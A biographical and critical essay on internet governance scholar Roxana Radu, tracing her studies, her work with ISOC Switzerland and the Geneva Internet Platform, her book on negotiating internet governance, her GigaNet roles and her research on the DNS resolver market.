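# Roxana Radu: from internet governance research in Geneva to Oxford's Blavatnik School

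## Education and policy work in Geneva, to 2018

Roxana Radu is Associate Professor of Digital Technologies and Public Policy at the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and a Hugh Price Fellow at Jesus College. She studies how technology is governed and how internet policy is made, and according to the Blavatnik School's *Roxana Radu*, she often advises governments and international organisations. She trained as a political scientist in Bucharest, Budapest and Geneva, and worked for Swiss internet policy organisations while writing her doctorate.

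Internet governance is the making of rules, standards and policies for the internet by governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society. No single authority is in charge. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force agree on the core protocols that let computers exchange data. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body set up in 1998, coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them. For years it carried out the central part of this work, the IANA functions, under a contract with the United States government. On 14 March 2014, the US government announced that it would end the contract and hand its oversight role to a global process open to all interested groups, Cerf recounts in *ICANN's Role in the Internet Governance System*.

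Diplomats had taken up the subject a decade earlier at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the United Nations held in 2003 and 2005. The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting that discusses internet policy but takes no binding decisions. More than 1,200 people attended the first one, in Athens in 2006, according to Elon University's *An interview transcript from the first Internet Governance Forum*. In APNIC's *Q&A with Markus Kummer*, Kummer, who used to run the forum's secretariat, called it the only multi-stakeholder platform under a UN umbrella. Multi-stakeholder participation means that companies, technical experts and civil society take part in debate or decisions alongside governments. By 2015, Radu was working on the disputed question of how much such participation changes the decisions.

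Much of this diplomacy happens in Geneva because the UN bodies that handle parts of it are there: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for networks, the World Intellectual Property Organization for copyright, and the Human Rights Council for privacy and free expression. The IGF secretariat is also in the city. The Geneva Internet Platform, a centre for dialogue and training where Radu later worked, says that more than half of digital policy issues are addressed in Geneva. That figure comes from a 2013 study by DiploFoundation, which runs the platform, and depends heavily on what one counts as an issue. It still gives a sense of why a small country's mission, with few diplomats, cannot follow all these meetings.

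### Studies in Bucharest, Budapest and Geneva

Radu took a BA in political science at the University of Bucharest from September 2005 to June 2008, spending the 2006–07 academic year on exchange at the University of Bologna's campus in Forlì. She then took an MA in political science at Central European University in Budapest from 2008 to 2010. According to Jesus College, Oxford, which is also the source for these dates, she graduated with the highest distinction and won a prize for the best master's thesis.

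Before her doctorate she also worked at the university's Center for Media and Communication Studies as a programme coordinator and researcher, on media regulation, the social uses of new technologies and the strengthening of civil society. Her early publications in this area include a 2014 chapter with Kristina Irion on delegating powers to independent media regulators, and an article from the same year on Debate Europe, an online consultation by the European Union. Oxford's Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy lists both.

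Radu entered internet governance as many newcomers do, through online courses and then regional meetings. She attended the European Dialogue on Internet Governance in Madrid in 2010 and in Belgrade in 2011, the year she also joined an Internet Society training programme for future leaders. The society, a non-profit founded in 1992, is the institutional home of the Internet Engineering Task Force and has offices in Reston, Virginia, and in Geneva.

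In September 2011 she began a PhD in international relations and political science at the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies in Geneva. Jesus College lists one research stay, at the Hertie School of Governance in Berlin from February to June 2013, where she worked on public policy analysis. In September 2016 she defended her thesis on how states and other actors negotiate global rules for the internet. It won a prize and led to her 2019 book.

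### Baku, and the meaning of security

The Internet Society sent Radu to the seventh IGF in Baku in November 2012 as one of 17 "ambassadors". These were young people who would speak in workshops and raise the concerns of their home communities. She sat on two panels, one on reconciling the freedom to share with intellectual property and the other on human rights online. In ISOC Switzerland's *Interview with Roxana Radu*, dated 3 December 2012, she noted that free expression was a lively topic in a host country known for imprisoning bloggers. She valued "having a seat at the table" and wanted the forum to do more to involve young people and women, above all from developing countries. At this stage she treated wider participation as an unqualified good and named awareness and access as the obstacles to it.

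That same week, at the annual symposium of GigaNet, an association of internet governance researchers, she received comments on a paper about the UN General Assembly, a much more closed venue. In *Negotiating meanings for security in the cyberspace*, Radu (2013) analysed all General Assembly resolutions from 1998 to 2011 on the political and military side of internet security, along with three ITU resolutions from 2010, to see what role they gave the state. The Assembly never adopted an official definition of internet security in those years. She argued that, as a result, states could agree only on sharing information and best practice and on voluntary activities, and never arrived at an integrated plan for protection.

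Radu's argument treats the meaning of "security" as something negotiators settle, or fail to settle, rather than a technical condition they describe. Wolff (2016) provides some support from outside the General Assembly. In *What we talk about when we talk about cybersecurity*, she found that participants at internet governance meetings generally agree that better security is needed but rarely agree on how to get it, partly because the word means different things to different groups. It is less certain whether the lack of a definition causes the disagreement or results from it, since states that do not want binding duties have a reason to leave the term undefined. The wording of resolutions cannot settle this alone, because resolutions are the end product of bargaining. Radu also warned that events in other institutions might have shaped the language she was studying.

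Her other early titles are closely related to this theme. She published a 2012 chapter on the state's monopoly of violence in cyberspace and a 2013 chapter on power and "global governmentality", a term from Michel Foucault's work for governing through knowledge and routine as well as command. In 2014 she edited *The Evolution of Global Internet Governance* with Jean-Marie Chenou and Rolf H. Weber, and in 2015 she and Chenou wrote on the European approach to the control of data.

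### Chair of Internet Society Switzerland

The Internet Society's Swiss chapter focuses mainly on technology, according to ISOC Switzerland's *About ISOC CH*, but it also represents its members on public policy. It is small, with 88 people paying the 40-franc membership fee for 2016. Its members elected Radu vice-chair for internal affairs on 4 April 2014, by 23 votes with one abstention, according to ISOC Switzerland's *ISOC-CH Annual General Assembly* (2014). On 8 April 2016, all 20 members who voted elected her chair, according to the minutes in ISOC Switzerland's *ISOC-CH Annual General Assembly* (2016). Kummer, the former head of the IGF secretariat, became one of her two vice-chairs.

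As chair, she led the chapter's work on national internet policy, which in Switzerland involved referendums. Swiss citizens can force a popular vote on a new federal law if they collect 50,000 valid signatures in time. The assembly that elected Radu also voted, 16 to 1, to keep supporting the campaign against revised surveillance laws. According to ISOC Switzerland's *ISOC-CH General Activity Report 2016-17* (2017), campaigners gathered more than 50,000 signatures against a law on lawful interception but could not validate enough of them before the deadline. A second law, on the intelligence service, went to a vote. The chapter opposed it because it might open the way to mass surveillance, but a large majority of voters accepted it.

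The next dispute concerned a gambling bill that would make internet providers block foreign betting sites without a Swiss licence. The chapter, the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft and several business associations jointly proposed removing the blocking provisions, and a parliamentary committee did so in January 2017. The full chamber then put them back. Members debated what to do at the assembly of 29 March 2017, which Radu chaired and which re-elected her. ISOC Switzerland's *Minutes of the ISOC-CH General Assembly 2017* (2017) records the arguments. Some thought a referendum unwinnable and worried about who their allies would be. One feared that a lost vote would make later blocking harder to challenge, while another replied that staying silent would let parliament do as it liked. They agreed to wait for an actual referendum and then consult the members. From September 2017 the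 chapter helped to collect signatures, and in January 2018 it announced that the count had reached 50,000.

These were the association's positions, and other members did much of the work, including the testimony in parliament, so the positions are weak evidence of Radu's own views on blocking. According to ISOC Switzerland's *General Activity Report 2017-2018* (2018), Radu herself spoke at the IGF in Geneva in December 2017 on Switzerland's digital strategy. She also wrote about a two-year project, supported by a 30,000-dollar Internet Society grant, to turn the protocols of the encryption tool pretty Easy privacy into open standards.

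Her chairmanship ended on 27 April 2018, when the assembly elected Michael Hausding to succeed her (Hill, 2018, *New ISOC-CH Board*).

### Programme manager at the Geneva Internet Platform

The Swiss federal offices for foreign affairs and for communications started the Geneva Internet Platform in 2014. DiploFoundation, a non-profit training organisation that Malta and Switzerland established in 2002, operates it. When the platform officially opened on 8 April, 20 diplomats were already taking its first course, studying internet policy before a large international meeting in São Paulo that month, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Geneva Internet Platform launches neutral ground for net governance* (2014) reported.

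The platform's main clients are the permanent missions in Geneva, especially those of small and developing countries. Digital Watch's *Open forum* (2016) summarises a session at the IGF in December 2016 in which Radu described the work. The platform briefed and trained diplomats and gave them a neutral place for discussion. It also ran an online observatory that tracked more than 40 policy issues, and published a monthly newsletter. On the last Tuesday of each month it held a briefing, which groups in Jakarta, Tunis, Rio de Janeiro and Belgrade joined online and followed with their own discussions. The programme manager's job included some routine organising, and Radu was the contact for an introductory briefing for diplomatic staff in September 2016, according to Digital Watch's *Diplomatic Staff Briefing on Internet Governance and Digital Policy* (2016).

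Her biographies give May 2018 as the end of this post but no start date. She must have started between November 2015, when Digital Watch's *Open forum* (2015) still named Tereza Horejsova as the platform's coordinator, and the autumn of 2016. According to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2016* (2016), Horejsova told the December 2016 session that Radu had taken over the project after Horejsova left Switzerland. Radu is not listed as an author in the January 2016 issue of the *Geneva Digital Watch newsletter*, by Belitska, Borg Psaila and colleagues (2016), but she contributed to issue 10, which Borg Psaila, Honsberger and colleagues produced later that year. She therefore most likely started in the first half of 2016, though she could have written for the newsletter before managing the programme.

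### Crowdsourcing and its limits

The platform's first students were preparing for NETmundial, a meeting held in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance had shaken confidence in how the internet was run. Radu used it as one of two cases in a 2015 article with the legal scholar Nicolo Zingales and the policy researcher Enrico Calandro. They asked whether crowdsourcing, the open collection of ideas online, could bring what they called the "undefined many" into decisions that a few people usually make.

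Their other case was an ICANN advisory panel on multi-stakeholder innovation, which collected suggestions through a web platform between November 2013 and January 2014. In GovLab's *Proposal 2 for ICANN* (2014), the panel argued for crowdsourcing on the grounds that a global institution's legitimacy depends on including the people its decisions affect.

*Crowdsourcing ideas as an emerging form of multistakeholder participation in Internet governance* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2015) found that the two consultations turned out very differently. The ICANN platform took input only in English and drew too few people to give the public a significant role in reforming the organisation. NETmundial drew comments from all over the world while its outcome document was still being prepared, and a separate site gathered comments in Portuguese. The three authors attributed much of the difference to design.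 But NETmundial was also a prominent political event, opened by Brazil's president, while the ICANN panel was an advisory exercise inside one organisation. The two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of the turnout the design explains.

Their account of what happened to the comments afterwards is more persuasive, because it does not rest on the comparison. The committee that drafted the NETmundial document favoured "mainstream" and "uncontroversial" contributions. A higher committee then commented on the draft, and the public had no means of deliberating online about its proposals. Nobody had elected the people who chose what to keep, and they owed no one a reason for what they left out. Radu and her co-authors called this an agency problem: contributors hand their input to agents whom they cannot hold to account. They concluded that crowdsourcing can empower people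 only where

- enough of the community is interested, with expertise that goes beyond the technical;
- procedures exist for collecting and screening ideas;
- the institution commits itself to fixed rules on how it will use the feedback.

This view is more guarded than the one in her interview from Baku. Participation is worth little if the people who write the text can ignore the participants.

Others had similar doubts about these events. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) reported complaints that NETmundial lacked clear and transparent procedures, and noted that Russia, India, Cuba and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 had voiced dissent from a statement adopted by consensus. In a parallel Brazilian consultation, visitors to a website saw two proposals at a time and picked the better one, or added their own. The organisers said in the Internet Governance Forum's *Crowdsourced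 Ideas For IG* (2014) that it drew almost 280,000 votes on about 300 proposals, but a high vote count does not resolve the complaints about procedure. Ricardo Poppi, one of the organisers, also said that connecting the consultation to the main conference had been a challenge.

Sarah Myers West, who studied NETmundial separately, took the criticism further. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *How do we encourage greater public inclusion in Internet governance debates?* (2017), she praised the organisers for trying to include the public but doubted that participation technology alone could overcome unequal resources. Governments and companies arrive with narrow, settled aims, while newcomers struggle with the technical language. Radu and her co-authors proposed mostly procedural remedies, and better rules for handling comments would not remove this inequality. Training and briefings like those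 the Geneva Internet Platform offers are aimed at it more directly, but the platform's tallies of courses and local groups do not measure whether small countries gained any influence.

However, Rodrigo de la Parra of ICANN told the same 2014 IGF workshop that the rulebook for new domain endings had taken seven or eight years because governments, companies and civil society all raised serious concerns that the community had to address. He was speaking for his own organisation, but a delay of that length suggests that consultation can affect a decision. The groups he described were organised and could keep up the pressure for years, while the public that ICANN's innovation panel invited to contribute online had from November to January.

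## The doctoral thesis and the book "Negotiating Internet Governance"

Radu worked on her doctoral thesis, *Global Rules for Emerging Issue Domains*, while she was working on internet policy in Geneva. The thesis treated the internet as a recent case of a general process in which a new policy field acquires rules, institutions and people who run it. Her supervisor was Thomas Biersteker, a professor at the Graduate Institute who had studied how private bodies gain authority across borders.

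In 2017 the thesis won the Swiss Network for International Studies (SNIS) award of 10,000 francs for the best doctoral thesis in international studies at a Swiss university. Radu shared the award with Julien Debonneville of the University of Geneva, who had written about domestic workers migrating from the Philippines. According to the Graduate Institute (2017), the jury praised her thesis for being interdisciplinary and for treating a very complex issue clearly. Both qualities matter for this award because SNIS wants findings that a wider audience can follow and that are relevant to the work of international organisations.

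Oxford University Press published the revised thesis in 2019 as an open-access book, with support from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Biersteker wrote the foreword, so the jury's opinion is more independent than his.

### Governance as something people do

In *Negotiating Internet Governance*, Radu (2019) asked how governance emerges and takes shape in a new global field. In her reading, earlier explanations traced it to a practical need for coordination, a powerful state, private initiative or informal contacts. She objected that scholars had mostly assumed these origins instead of studying them, and had rarely followed a field over decades.

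Radu argues that people "enact" governance, meaning that it exists because they carry it out through acts they repeat until others expect them. She took much of this from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that people usually reproduce the rules of a field unintentionally, by acting strategically within it.

The case for this view is strongest in the internet's early years. Treaties do not account for why engineers around the world followed technical standards that nobody could enforce. Engineers followed them because they worked and because the people who wrote them kept asking for comments. Organisations later formed around this practice. Radu argued that explaining the resulting order requires looking together at the mechanisms that produce rules, the actors who use them and the "anchoring practices", routines that hold a policy community together and settle who takes part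 in it.

She sorted the mechanisms into three types.

- **Legal enshrinement** covers treaties, court judgments and other acts that bind. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime is an example, and countries outside the Council can join it too.
- **Institutional solidification** means giving a concern a lasting home, such as a specialised body, an action plan or a regular ranking. The Article 29 Working Party, a European expert group on data protection, dates from 1995.
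- **Modelling** tries to shape what others do without binding them. It includes declarations, and also practical templates such as the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce from the UN's trade law commission, which countries can copy into their own statutes.

Modelling is largely what lawyers call soft law, meaning commitments that are not legally binding. It is open to companies and civil society as well as states, and it usually takes less time to negotiate than a treaty.

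### Routines that outlast their makers

The oldest anchoring practice, the "Request for Comments", dates from 1969, when Steve Crocker, a young computer scientist, was helping to design a network between four American research centres. He and his colleagues needed to write down their ideas but had no authority to tell anyone what to do, so he gave every note that name, however formal it was. He expected the practice to last a few months. By 2018 the series had passed 8,400 documents, and the Internet Engineering Task Force still uses it to publish standards. The task force's working groups look for "rough consensus", which the chair sometimes gauges by asking people to hum for or against a proposal.

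Multi-stakeholder participation became the second such routine around the time ICANN was created in 1998. ICANN sorted its participants into groups and drew legitimacy from their variety. Many developing countries felt they lost out, because an intergovernmental body would have given each of them an equal vote. With their backing, China proposed an internet treaty and a global internet organisation in December 2003. Radu noted that multi-stakeholder participation became so dominant that people could hardly examine it critically without seeming to oppose it.

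After WSIS, institutions increasingly turned to ad hoc expert groups. These groups meet for a limited time, often under a rule that lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, and usually produce a report. The Global Commission on Internet Governance, which two think tanks launched in January 2014, had 29 members under Carl Bildt, then Sweden's foreign minister. Senior figures filled most of these groups, which seldom proposed radical reform. Power in the groups lies with whoever chooses the experts, much as Radu's article on crowdsourcing had placed it with the people who choose which comments to keep.

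Her history shows convincingly that these routines spread from one organisation to another and outlasted the people who started them. But she studied one field in depth and did not compare it with a new field that lacked such routines, so a reader cannot tell whether the internet's rules would have turned out differently without them. The same limit applies to her broader claim about how new global fields emerge.

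### What 311 instruments show

To trace the mechanisms over time, Radu built a dataset of 311 governance instruments: regional or global agreements, rulings, bodies, guidelines and declarations that shape how the internet is run. She did most of the collecting between September 2014 and June 2015. She started from two existing maps of the field, one from the Digital Watch observatory and one from a UN commission on science and technology, and checked the entries against official websites and press reports.

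Radu included only instruments that were formal outcomes with a lasting effect in their area. She left out national policies unless they had influenced decisions critical to internet governance. For each entry, she recorded the year, origin, geographical reach and type of mechanism, and whether it dealt specifically with the internet or only touched on it.

The book gives the percentage of each type of instrument in each period. The counts below are approximate conversions of those percentages, and the legal figure for 2005–15 is the remainder after subtracting the other types.

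| Period | All instruments | Legal enshrinement | Institutional solidification | Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–93 | 25 | 12 (48%) | 7 (28%) | 6 (24%) |
| 1994–2004 | 74 | 20 (27%) | 22 (30%) | 32 (43%) |
| 2005–15 | 212 | 34 (16%) | 66 (31%) | 112 (53%) |

The pace rose from about one new instrument a year in the first period to 19 a year in the last. Binding law did not retreat: the number of legal instruments nearly tripled. But soft law grew so much faster that the legal share fell from almost half to about a sixth. (Radu described modelling as the majority already in 1994–2004, although her own figures put it at 43%.)

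The subject matter changed as well. Early instruments were mostly general rules on telecommunications or data that happened to cover the internet. Radu contrasted these with the 74 instruments from 1994–2004, more than half of which dealt with the internet directly. After 2005, about a third concerned security and another third civil liberties, such as privacy and free expression.

Some of this growth may come from the method. Recent instruments are easier to find online than those of the 1970s. The test of lasting effect must also have been looser for the newest entries, since nobody collecting data in 2015 could know which of that year's initiatives would last. Radu conceded that some instruments were more visible than others and that her survey was not exhaustive. Even so, a rise from 25 to 212 is too large for these problems to explain fully.

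### Counting is not weighing

Every instrument is one entry in the dataset, whatever its force. The Convention on Cybercrime counts once, and so does a Boston Consulting Group index of countries' internet use. In 2014 Google lost a case in the European Union's highest court, which ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain links about them. That ruling is also a single entry, yet within a year Google had received 253,258 requests covering 918,699 links. The ruling shifted some power to Google, which made the first decision on each request and kept 58.7% of the links it evaluated. Counting instruments doesn't measure how much power the ruling shifted or identify who gained it.

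Radu acknowledged that the instruments "have a different standing and cannot be treated in the same way". She therefore placed them on a scale from hard to soft law and added historical analysis. The scale helps distinguish the instruments by legal force, but not by influence. For example, the dataset classes Facebook's Free Basics, a programme that offered poor countries free access to a few websites, as a strategic framework, along with the UN's Millennium Development Goals.

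The dataset's omissions are a bigger problem. By Radu's account, technical standards were the main way of governing the internet until the mid-1990s. The Requests for Comments had passed number 1,300 by 1992, yet the dataset holds only 25 instruments for the whole period to 1993, and the largest group is treaties and similar agreements. Radu also wrote that contracts between companies, and between companies and their users, became the main instruments of the new online market, but most of these are confidential, so she could not collect them.

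The figures are therefore good evidence that public bodies and formal rules multiplied in the field, but they are little help in judging who prevailed. Radu's argument on that point depends on the historical chapters and her own observations.

### An insider's view of the community

Over seven years, Radu took part in more than two dozen internet governance processes and meetings, which her work in Geneva helped her access. She also went to the social events around them. She wrote that she belonged to the communities she was studying and had absorbed their procedures and rules of thumb.

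On controversial points she checked the exact wording in the original documents, asked experts informally for their opinion and, where possible, attended a relevant meeting herself. Checking the documents is the strongest of these safeguards, because other researchers can repeat it. The experts she consulted mostly belonged to the same circle, and nobody else can check what they told her in private.

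Radu's chapter on the community does not flatter it, which suggests that her closeness to this circle had not made her protective of it. She described a small core of old-timers who set the tone for a larger, more passive membership. In formal UN meetings, speakers called established participants by their first names, and newcomers had to learn who "Bertrand" or "Avri" was before they could move closer to the centre. People from developing countries remained under-represented, partly because so much of the work relied on volunteers who had the time for it. She even listed the Internet Society's ambassador scheme, which had brought her to Baku in 2012, among the programmes that immerse newcomers in the community's ways until they become practitioners.

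A likelier source of bias is Radu's access as an insider. She could watch people negotiate at conferences and in corridors, but she had no comparable view inside security ministries or the companies that were buying undersea cables or deciding what their users could post. All three of her anchoring practices are typical of meetings, working groups and mailing lists. Governance may have happened in those settings, but they were also the ones she could observe.

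### States, or the internet's own institutions?

A state-centred account of the same history would treat most of this activity as secondary. Governments paid for the early network, and the United States decided in the 1990s to leave much of it to private actors. Governments can also take back what they hand over, which Biersteker and Rodney Hall had called the reversibility of private authority. Radu gave plenty of evidence for this view without adopting it. China filters foreign websites, and the campaign group AccessNow documented 108 deliberate shutdowns of networks or services in 2017. The European Union's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

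Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, draws the opposite lesson from ICANN. In an interview, Hendrix's *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (2025), he argued that the internet community created an institution independent of nation states, and that people who scoff at the idea overlook how significant this was. He thinks territorial governments struggle to control a global infrastructure and are too nationalistic to govern it together. But he criticised ICANN for resisting an elected board for years, then sidelining the critics whom users had elected and finally abolishing the elections. Mueller is also an insider who took part in these disputes, and Radu named him among the experts whom organisers often invited to high-level working groups.

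Radu herself sees internet governance as hybrid, with public authorities and private actors sharing the rule-making. The end of American oversight on 1 October 2016 is the most useful case for comparing the three accounts. Until then, a US agency had to approve every change ICANN wanted to make to the central list of internet domains. According to Radu, it never refused one. Someone who shares Mueller's view can infer that the engineers were governing themselves all along. A state-centred reader can reply that ICANN may have avoided asking for anything Washington would reject. Evidence that ICANN had dropped or altered plans because it expected a refusal would help to decide between these readings.

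In Mueller's account, states played a large part in the transition. Other governments kept pointing out that the US government advocated private management while holding special powers over ICANN, and Snowden's disclosures added to the pressure. The US government then chose to give up those powers, on condition that ICANN reform itself. ICANN is still a Californian corporation, subject to Californian law. Mueller's case is strongest for names and numbers, where operators everywhere need one consistent system. It is weaker for content and personal data, because a state can impose its own rules on the companies and networks within its reach.

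A state's reach over the internet has limits. In a case that began in 2000, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and a court in California then found the order unenforceable under American free speech law. Because the obstacle was another state, the case doesn't support the idea that the internet governs itself, or suggest that any one government is in charge.

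The concept of hybrid governance fits all these cases, which is both its appeal and its weakness, since some mixture of public and private power exists almost everywhere. The concept would have to predict which side prevails in a clash to be more than a description, and Radu's framework is better at recording clashes than at predicting their outcomes.

### Artificial intelligence and stalled talks

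Radu followed events up to September 2018, well beyond the dataset, and found that a few companies had become powerful enough to propose rules to governments. Microsoft called for a Digital Geneva Convention to protect civilians from state cyberattacks. States were reluctant, so in April 2018 the company launched a voluntary industry accord instead, which had 45 signatories by June. In 2017, 116 founders and leaders of robotics and AI companies petitioned the UN to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which governments were already discussing.

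A UN group of government experts on information security had failed to agree on how to word state responsibility and the right to self-defence in cyberspace, and different coalitions were drawing up their own rules. The impasse resembled the one in the General Assembly that Radu had described in 2013.

Many governments acted at home instead. In the three years from 2015, 34 countries passed more than 35 laws on cybersecurity, data protection or online expression, many of which had effects abroad. By mid-2018, Radu counted 22 countries that had begun or finished a national strategy for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence. Her dataset mostly excluded national policies, so it would have included very little of this activity. She later studied national AI strategies separately.

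## Research posts, GigaNet and the appointment at Oxford

After leaving the Geneva Internet Platform in May 2018, Radu became a postdoctoral researcher in the Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy, part of Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies. She studied internet regulation, algorithms and the production of knowledge in the public sphere. Her title in OxTalks, the university's events listing, suggests that the Swiss National Science Foundation funded the post. She was in Oxford by 18 June 2019, when the centre hosted the launch of her book. A biography from UNU-CRIS, a United Nations University institute in Bruges, lists her in the same post in April 2021 and also as affiliated with the Graduate Institute in Geneva and Central European University.

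She also held a postdoctoral fellowship at GTGLab, a research group at the University of Geneva. Its dates are unclear, but it most likely came after the Oxford research post, in 2021 or 2022. The April 2021 biography doesn't mention it, and an undated one at MediaLaws, a media law site, describes her as a fellow in Geneva and only a research associate in Oxford.

Her next employer, the Blavatnik School of Government, teaches current and future leaders, researches public policy and works with governments. Its flagship degree is the Master of Public Policy, according to the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Tom Simpson appointed as Alfred Landecker Professor of Values and Public Policy*. Radu joined as Departmental Lecturer in Technology and Public Policy and later became Associate Professor of Digital Technologies and Public Policy. Neither appointment has a firm date, but she had joined the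 school by 28 November 2022, when GigaNet's *2022 Annual Symposium Programme* listed it as her affiliation, and she was an associate professor by July 2024. Job titles in online listings are unreliable here, since OxTalks still called her a postdoctoral researcher when she spoke on ransomware in November 2024.

Radu is Hugh Price Fellow in Digital Technologies and Public Policy at Jesus College, Oxford, which lists internet governance among the subjects she teaches to postgraduates. The college's general list of members gives her title as "Supernumerary Fellow", which is probably an older title. Oxford often ties associate professorships like hers to a college. The University of Oxford (2023) advertised another one at the Blavatnik School jointly with Exeter College, to become permanent after a review in the first five years.

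### GigaNet and its symposium

In January 2020, while still a postdoctoral researcher, Radu won election as programme chair of GigaNet, the volunteer-run association that had discussed her paper on security at its symposium in Baku. GigaNet grew out of WSIS. Mueller (2017), one of the founders, recalls that many academics had taken part in the summit and found, when it ended in 2005, that research on internet governance had no natural home. About 40 of them, from 20 countries, met in a German village in June 2006. That November they held their first symposium in a small, packed room in Athens, alongside the first IGF.

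GigaNet organises the symposium independently, but usually holds it on the IGF's "Day Zero", before the main programme begins. This brings researchers close to the diplomats, engineers and companies they study, but also makes them dependent on the forum for space. GigaNet's *2025 Symposium program announced* (2025) welcomed the IGF's decision to give it a full day in a good room again, and attendees had to register for the UN event. Mueller notes that members had reconsidered the link with the IGF from time to time and always kept it. GigaNet also held part of its 2024 symposium online in February 2025 and scheduled another online symposium for November 2026.

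As GigaNet's programme chair for three years, Radu coordinated the call for papers, the reviews and the choice of speakers. Her term included a fully virtual symposium in December 2021, with panels on platform regulation, privacy, digital sovereignty and the pandemic. In earlier work, she had criticised consultations in which a few unaccountable people decide whose ideas count. GigaNet's procedure offers some protection against that, since 29 other researchers sat on the 2022 committee and reviewers judged abstracts without seeing the authors' names.

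She then succeeded Dmitry Epstein as chair of the whole network for a two-year term from January 2023, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. The chair is GigaNet's main public contact, coordinates its work and runs its steering committee meetings. In July 2024 Radu was one of five experts who led sessions at GigaNet's first summer school, in Łódź, Poland, on internet satellites and international law.

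Her term as chair ended at the end of 2024. Late that year GigaNet called for nominations for chair, with a deadline of 7 December. Jamal Shahin, who had been programme chair during her term, introduced himself as chair at the symposium in Norway on 23 June 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #174 Giganet Annual Academic Symposium* (2025). GigaNet lists his term as ending in 2026, and terms last two years, so he must have taken over around the start of 2025. The University of Oxford's *Professor Roxana Radu* still lists her as chair, which is out of date.

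### Who looks up the internet's names

Radu's first study from these years was about recursive resolvers, a service that most people use constantly without noticing. When someone opens a website, their device sends the site's name to a resolver. The resolver finds the servers responsible for that name, gets the matching numerical address from them and sends it back within milliseconds. Whoever runs the resolver can see which names a user looks up and can block some of them. Internet providers traditionally ran resolvers for their own customers, but Google, Cloudflare and other companies now offer "open" resolvers that anyone can use for free.

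In the study, Radu and Michael Hausding, her successor as chair of Internet Society Switzerland, examined how the market had shifted between 2016 and mid-2019. According to the abstract in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *New study on consolidation in the domain name market* (2020), they argued that new privacy and security technologies favour large global companies, which are better equipped to adopt them and can offer the resulting services for free.

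On mobile platforms in the first half of 2019, services other than the user's own provider handled more than half of all DNS queries. In *Trends in the DNS resolver market*, a set of slides on the study, Radu and Hausding report that Google and Cloudflare together answered 49.7% of the queries measured. Newcomers could still grow quickly, since Cloudflare and Quad9, both launched after 2016, ranked second and third among the alternative services.

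Radu and Hausding acknowledged that the big resolvers were quick to adopt protections against malware and phishing, but they worried mainly about regulation. Internet providers must follow national telecommunications law, while the leading open resolvers operated from the United States and processed data outside their users' jurisdictions. The companies also had a reason to want the traffic, because they can make money from the data a free resolver collects.

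The 49.7% figure may not hold beyond the sample. The slides chart data for 2016 and 2019 from the Open Observatory of Network Interference, whose volunteers test their connections for censorship. The dates suggest that the figure comes from this data. If so, it describes unusual users, some of whom have good reason to avoid their provider's resolver. Radu and Hausding warned that "all measurements are biased" and called for long-term monitoring.

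APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reaches a much broader sample. It places online advertisements containing a small script that makes each viewer's device look up a unique name, and records which resolver queries that name. Using this method, APNIC (2019) put Google's share at just over 9% of users, counting only the first resolver to query the name. APNIC's *Centrality in the Internet's names* (2026) gives more recent figures, which count every resolver that receives a query. These shares add up to more than 100% because devices often send a query to several resolvers.

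| Resolver | Share of users, 2022 | Share of users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's own network | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| In another network in the same country | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| All open resolvers | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Google (open) | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| Cloudflare (open) | 3.2% | 5.1% |

APNIC concludes that the market as a whole is not centralised. Most people still use their own provider's resolver, and the open services gained less than two percentage points in four years. The open resolver market is very concentrated, however, with Google serving about two-thirds of the users and Cloudflare most of the rest. Google's share of first queries also seems to have risen, from just over 9% in 2019 to 17% in the 2026 article, if APNIC counted them the same way both times. Radu and Hausding were therefore probably right about the direction of change, but their headline figure greatly overstates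 its extent for ordinary users.

Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, questioned whether open resolvers were the right place to look for concentration. Its *Show me the market* (2019) found that in the 25 largest American networks, an average of 84% of users' lookups stayed within the network, while about 14% went to open resolvers. Many American cities have only a few broadband providers, so an open resolver gives customers there one more option for looking up names.

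The group also found that people in countries with fewer civil liberties used open resolvers somewhat more. The correlation was weak, at about 0.2, and came entirely from Asia, but it points to a problem with the argument about jurisdiction. National law protects users only if their government is not spying on them or blocking sites. If it is, a resolver abroad may be safer because local law cannot easily reach it.

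Concern about dependence on foreign companies is better founded in parts of central and eastern Africa, where Google's resolver is dominant. Most users there did not choose it. APNIC suggested in 2019 that some providers pass their customers' queries to Google because this costs less than running their own resolver. A failure or policy change at Google would affect these countries far more than the global averages imply.

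Radu returned to the subject in 2023 with an article on DNS4EU, a resolver that the European Union backed as a European alternative. APNIC found that DNS4EU had 0.1% of users worldwide by 2026. A public alternative does little to reduce dependence if providers and device makers don't change their default settings.

### Norms as a contest

In July 2021 Radu, Matthias Kettemann, Trisha Meyer and Shahin published a special issue of the journal *Telecommunications Policy* on how people and organisations promote norms for the internet. Political scientists call someone who campaigns for a new norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, a "norm entrepreneur". *Normfare*, the seven-page introduction, defines its title as "the assiduous development of norms of very different character". States, companies and standard-setters all do this. The norms may be public or private, formal or informal, and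 some take effect through the technology itself.

The four editors wanted to show where power lies when many actors write rules at once. Their introduction defines the concepts and sets out a research agenda, and the evidence comes from nine research papers (Geneva Graduate Institute, *Special issue on Normfare*, 2021). The contributors used case studies, ethnography, and legal and discourse analysis. According to UNU-CRIS's *Norm Entrepreneurship in Internet Governance*, Nanette Levinson wrote about a UN working group on cybersecurity, and Corinne Cath about human rights advocates inside the Internet Engineering Task Force.

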